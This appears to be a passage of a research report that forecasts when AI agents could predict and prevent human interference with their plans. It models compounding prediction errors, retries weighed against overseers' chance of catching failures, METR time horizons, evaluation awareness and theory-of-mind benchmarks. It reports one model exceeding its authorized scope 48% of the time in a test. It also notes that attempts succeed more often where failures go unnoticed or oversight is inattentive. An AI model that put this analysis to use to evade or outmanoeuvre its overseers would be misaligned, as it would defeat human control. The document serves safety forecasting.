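The first four are capabilities, but the fifth is a motive, which capability trends don't measure. Inclination can even fall as capability rises. OpenAI built a test for the release of GPT-6 Astra to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorized scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the more capable Astra did so 0% of the time. But overstepping to finish an assigned task is different from protecting a goal of one's own, so the test provides little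 evidence about whether either model has such a goal.

### How errors compound

Suppose the agent's plan depends on five predictions: who will read its report, what they will conclude, whether they will compare it with other records, what they would do about a gap, and whom they would tell. If each prediction is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n predictions are right with probability

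pⁿ.

| Accuracy of each prediction | All 5 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 80% to 95% per prediction more than doubles the chance that a plan relying on five predictions works, though it would look like a modest gain on a benchmark. With 20 predictions, the chance grows about thirtyfold. For an even chance of success, the agent needs 87% accuracy with five predictions and 97% with 20.

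By the same arithmetic, a model that scores respectably on single predictions can still fail often when several must all be right. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, models with thinking enabled answered about 60% of the certified fourth-order questions correctly. Five predictions of that difficulty would all be right only 8% of the time. The same arithmetic applies when a model must meet several goals at once. GPT-5 scored 60% to 70% on the larger tasks set by Slater and colleagues, which is about what it would score on tasks with three independent goals if it met each goal 87% of the time.

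### Shared mistakes, feedback and retries

An average accuracy score doesn't determine how often a whole plan would succeed. Predictions about one person are rarely independent. An agent that understands its operator well will tend to get all five right, and one that has misread the operator will tend to get several wrong. In the extreme case, it understands the operator perfectly 80% of the time and not at all the other 20%. Each prediction is still right 80% of the time, but the plan works 80% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if the predictions were independent. The plan can also do worse than 33%, because earlier steps change the situation, which probably makes the later predictions harder.

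Shared mistakes also make retries less useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate was 50%. Two independent attempts at 50% would succeed at least once 75% of the time. The real figure would be

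1/3 + (1/3 × 0.75) = 58%,

and no number of attempts would raise it above 67%. A model that misreads an overseer in the same way every time would face a similar ceiling.

Feedback helps more if the agent can use it to correct its mistakes. If the agent notices and corrects half of its wrong predictions before they matter, each step succeeds 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90% of the time instead of 80%, and the five-step plan succeeds 59% of the time instead of 33%. Models have become better at this kind of recovery in software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, examined about 30 failed runs each by GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs and o1 in two, although o1 gave up too early in half of its runs.

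Someone planning to prevent interference would get much less useful feedback than a programmer does. A program that fails usually produces an error message right away, but an overseer who becomes suspicious may say nothing, and the first clear sign of a mistake may be the interference itself. If each attempt works with probability P, and overseers catch and stop a failed attempt with probability d, the chance of eventual success with unlimited independent attempts is

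P / (P + (1 − P)d).

If each attempt has a 33% chance of success (P), a model that keeps retrying has a 33% chance of succeeding before it is caught if overseers catch every failure, 49% if they catch half, and 83% if they catch one in ten. Retries would therefore make a mediocre planner dangerous mainly where failures go unnoticed.

### The length of tasks

The fourth requirement has the longest and best-known trend series. Kwa and colleagues, who work mostly at METR, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave 170 such tasks to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. They fitted this curve to each model's results:

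chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). After METR (2026) revised the set of tasks, the estimated doubling time barely changed for the whole period but fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023. By May 2026, the test was nearly too easy for the leading models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),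 came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update's main results were a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

A 50% chance of success would be poor odds for an agent that might get only one attempt. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. If the curve holds at higher reliability, a fivefold gap at 80% implies a gap at 99% of about

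5^3.3 ≈ 200,

where 3.3 is the log-odds of 99% divided by the log-odds of 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so this stretches the curve well beyond the data. It still shows how far a headline figure can be from the reliability that a single attempt requires.

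The series doesn't separate extended thinking from other differences between models. Its tasks also have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. They test whether a model can work productively for a long time, but not whether it could do so while managing what someone else believes.

### Recognizing a test

Evidence on the first requirement comes mostly from studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. These studies often report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

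*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and reports that evaluation awareness increases predictably with size. It excluded Alibaba's Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes the trend. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC measured from the models' internal activity rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. In Google's Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. The fall in Gemma 2 is a problem for any general law because it remains even when Qwen is excluded.

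*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on thinking by comparing Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking changed AUROC by less than 0.015 in every pair, and no difference was statistically significant. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. The best of these open models scored 0.714, below the human level that Needham and colleagues reported in 2025.

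So far, thinking longer hasn't helped models recognize tests, and larger models aren't reliably better at it. These results come from open models, most of them small, and frontier models could be quite different. If frontier models do recognize tests better, results like Astra's 0% become harder to interpret, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Theory-of-mind tests on successive models

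For the second and third requirements, the available series are short and their results conflict. Newer models were far better at producing false beliefs in the game by Slater and colleagues, but the newest OpenAI models tested in MindGames, *SimpleToM* and *BehaviorBench* did no better than earlier ones or did worse.

| Series | Requirement | Models | Direction | Separates thinking from scale? |
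|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Long plans | 12 by 2025, 26 by May 2026 | Doubling every 4 to 7 months | No |
| Evaluation awareness by model size | Knowing its situation | 15 in one study, 8 in another | Disputed | No |
| Evaluation awareness, Qwen3 on and off | Knowing its situation | Several pairs | No change with thinking | Yes |
| Producing false beliefs by acting | Changing beliefs | 6 | Up | No |
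| MindGames, hidden condition | Changing beliefs | 2 OpenAI reasoning models | Flat or down | No |
| *SimpleToM*, behavior questions | Predicting behavior | 3 OpenAI models | Up, then down | No |
| *BehaviorBench*, player's next move | Predicting behavior | 3 GPT models | Down | No |

Two or three models are too few to support a forecast, and none of these tests measures how well a model predicts when an overseer would intervene. Still, the contrast with the time horizons matters because a plan needs all of its parts to work. If an agent is 99% reliable at carrying out its plan but predicts its overseers correctly only 30% of the time, improving its execution further would barely raise its chance of success.

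### Reasons to think it is near

Forecasters have repeatedly been surprised by how fast models improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest software horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is at the top of Cotra's January range.

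Progress may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz bases this on METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarizing it as finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is doing some of the research. Outsiders can't fully check this finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

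Thinking can also help a current model deal with an unfamiliar environment, which might make up for a lack of practice with overseers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on new games at six levels of reasoning effort. In one set of scores, the model went from 35.2% with no reasoning to 62.7% at maximum effort, although it scored only 17.5% at low effort. In the other set, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, which left little room for thinking to improve the result.

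Together with the compounding arithmetic, these findings make a serious case that an agent that can already work for the equivalent of a week might need only moderately better predictions about people before its plans began to work. Faster research could bring that improvement soon, but this last step in the argument is weak. Cotra and Mowshowitz are forecasting progress in software and AI research, and the tests of predicting people show no comparable progress so far.

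### Reasons to think it is far

Models have advanced fastest where a program can check their answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a recent acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up in the same way. A model's prediction of how an overseer will react is hard to check automatically. METR's November update included other tasks that are hard to check this way. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on tasks from Epoch AI's real work, none of six models met the standard Epoch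 AI sets for its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the most detailed case by comparing the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Extending METR's series with Epoch AI's general capability index gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). A factor of 133 is seven doublings, or about two and a half years at METR's recent rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the real delay could be longer.

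Naam discusses the possible objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand to a model can't succeed, the model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look much shorter than it is. Another objection comes from Kwa and colleagues, who rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that pattern held for predicting overseers, models' skill at it would lag behind their software skills by a fairly constant interval rather than stay out of reach. The theory-of-mind series don't show such steady improvement, but they are too short to rule it out.

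### Why these data give no date

Even if we accept METR's trend completely, the date it implies depends on how hard a plan to prevent interference would be and how reliably it would have to work. If the plan were as hard as an eight-hour software task and a 50% chance of success were enough, models passed that point in early 2026. If it were as hard as a 160-hour task and had to work 99% of the time, the horizon would have to double almost ten more times from 40 hours. That would take about three and a half years at one doubling every 131 days, or five and a half at one every 207 days. These assumptions give dates from early 2026 to 2032, without accounting for the requirements that the trend doesn't measure.

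Measurement error matters little by comparison. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of growth at the recent rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend in software tasks is therefore fairly solid, but it is hard to tell what it implies about a different skill, such as foreseeing and preventing human interference.

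Equal steps along the trend may not even reflect equal gains in software skill. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but a rapid rise through the 2-to-30-minute range may be weak evidence of how quickly a model will improve beyond it.

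Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so nobody can tell from a benchmark whether an advance was large or small. This undermines claims about the speed of progress more than it undermines forecasts of when models will pass a threshold. For those forecasts, it would be enough to know which score marks the threshold, even if the steps below it were unequal. Nobody has established, on any test, the score at which models could prevent human interference.

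The threshold also depends on who oversees the model. An agent that reports to one inattentive manager might need only one correct prediction, so 80% accuracy would give it an 80% chance of success. The same agent might need twenty correct predictions to prevent interference by several attentive overseers who compared their records, and it would succeed about 1% of the time if the predictions were independent. A model might therefore be able to prevent interference at one company years before it could at another.
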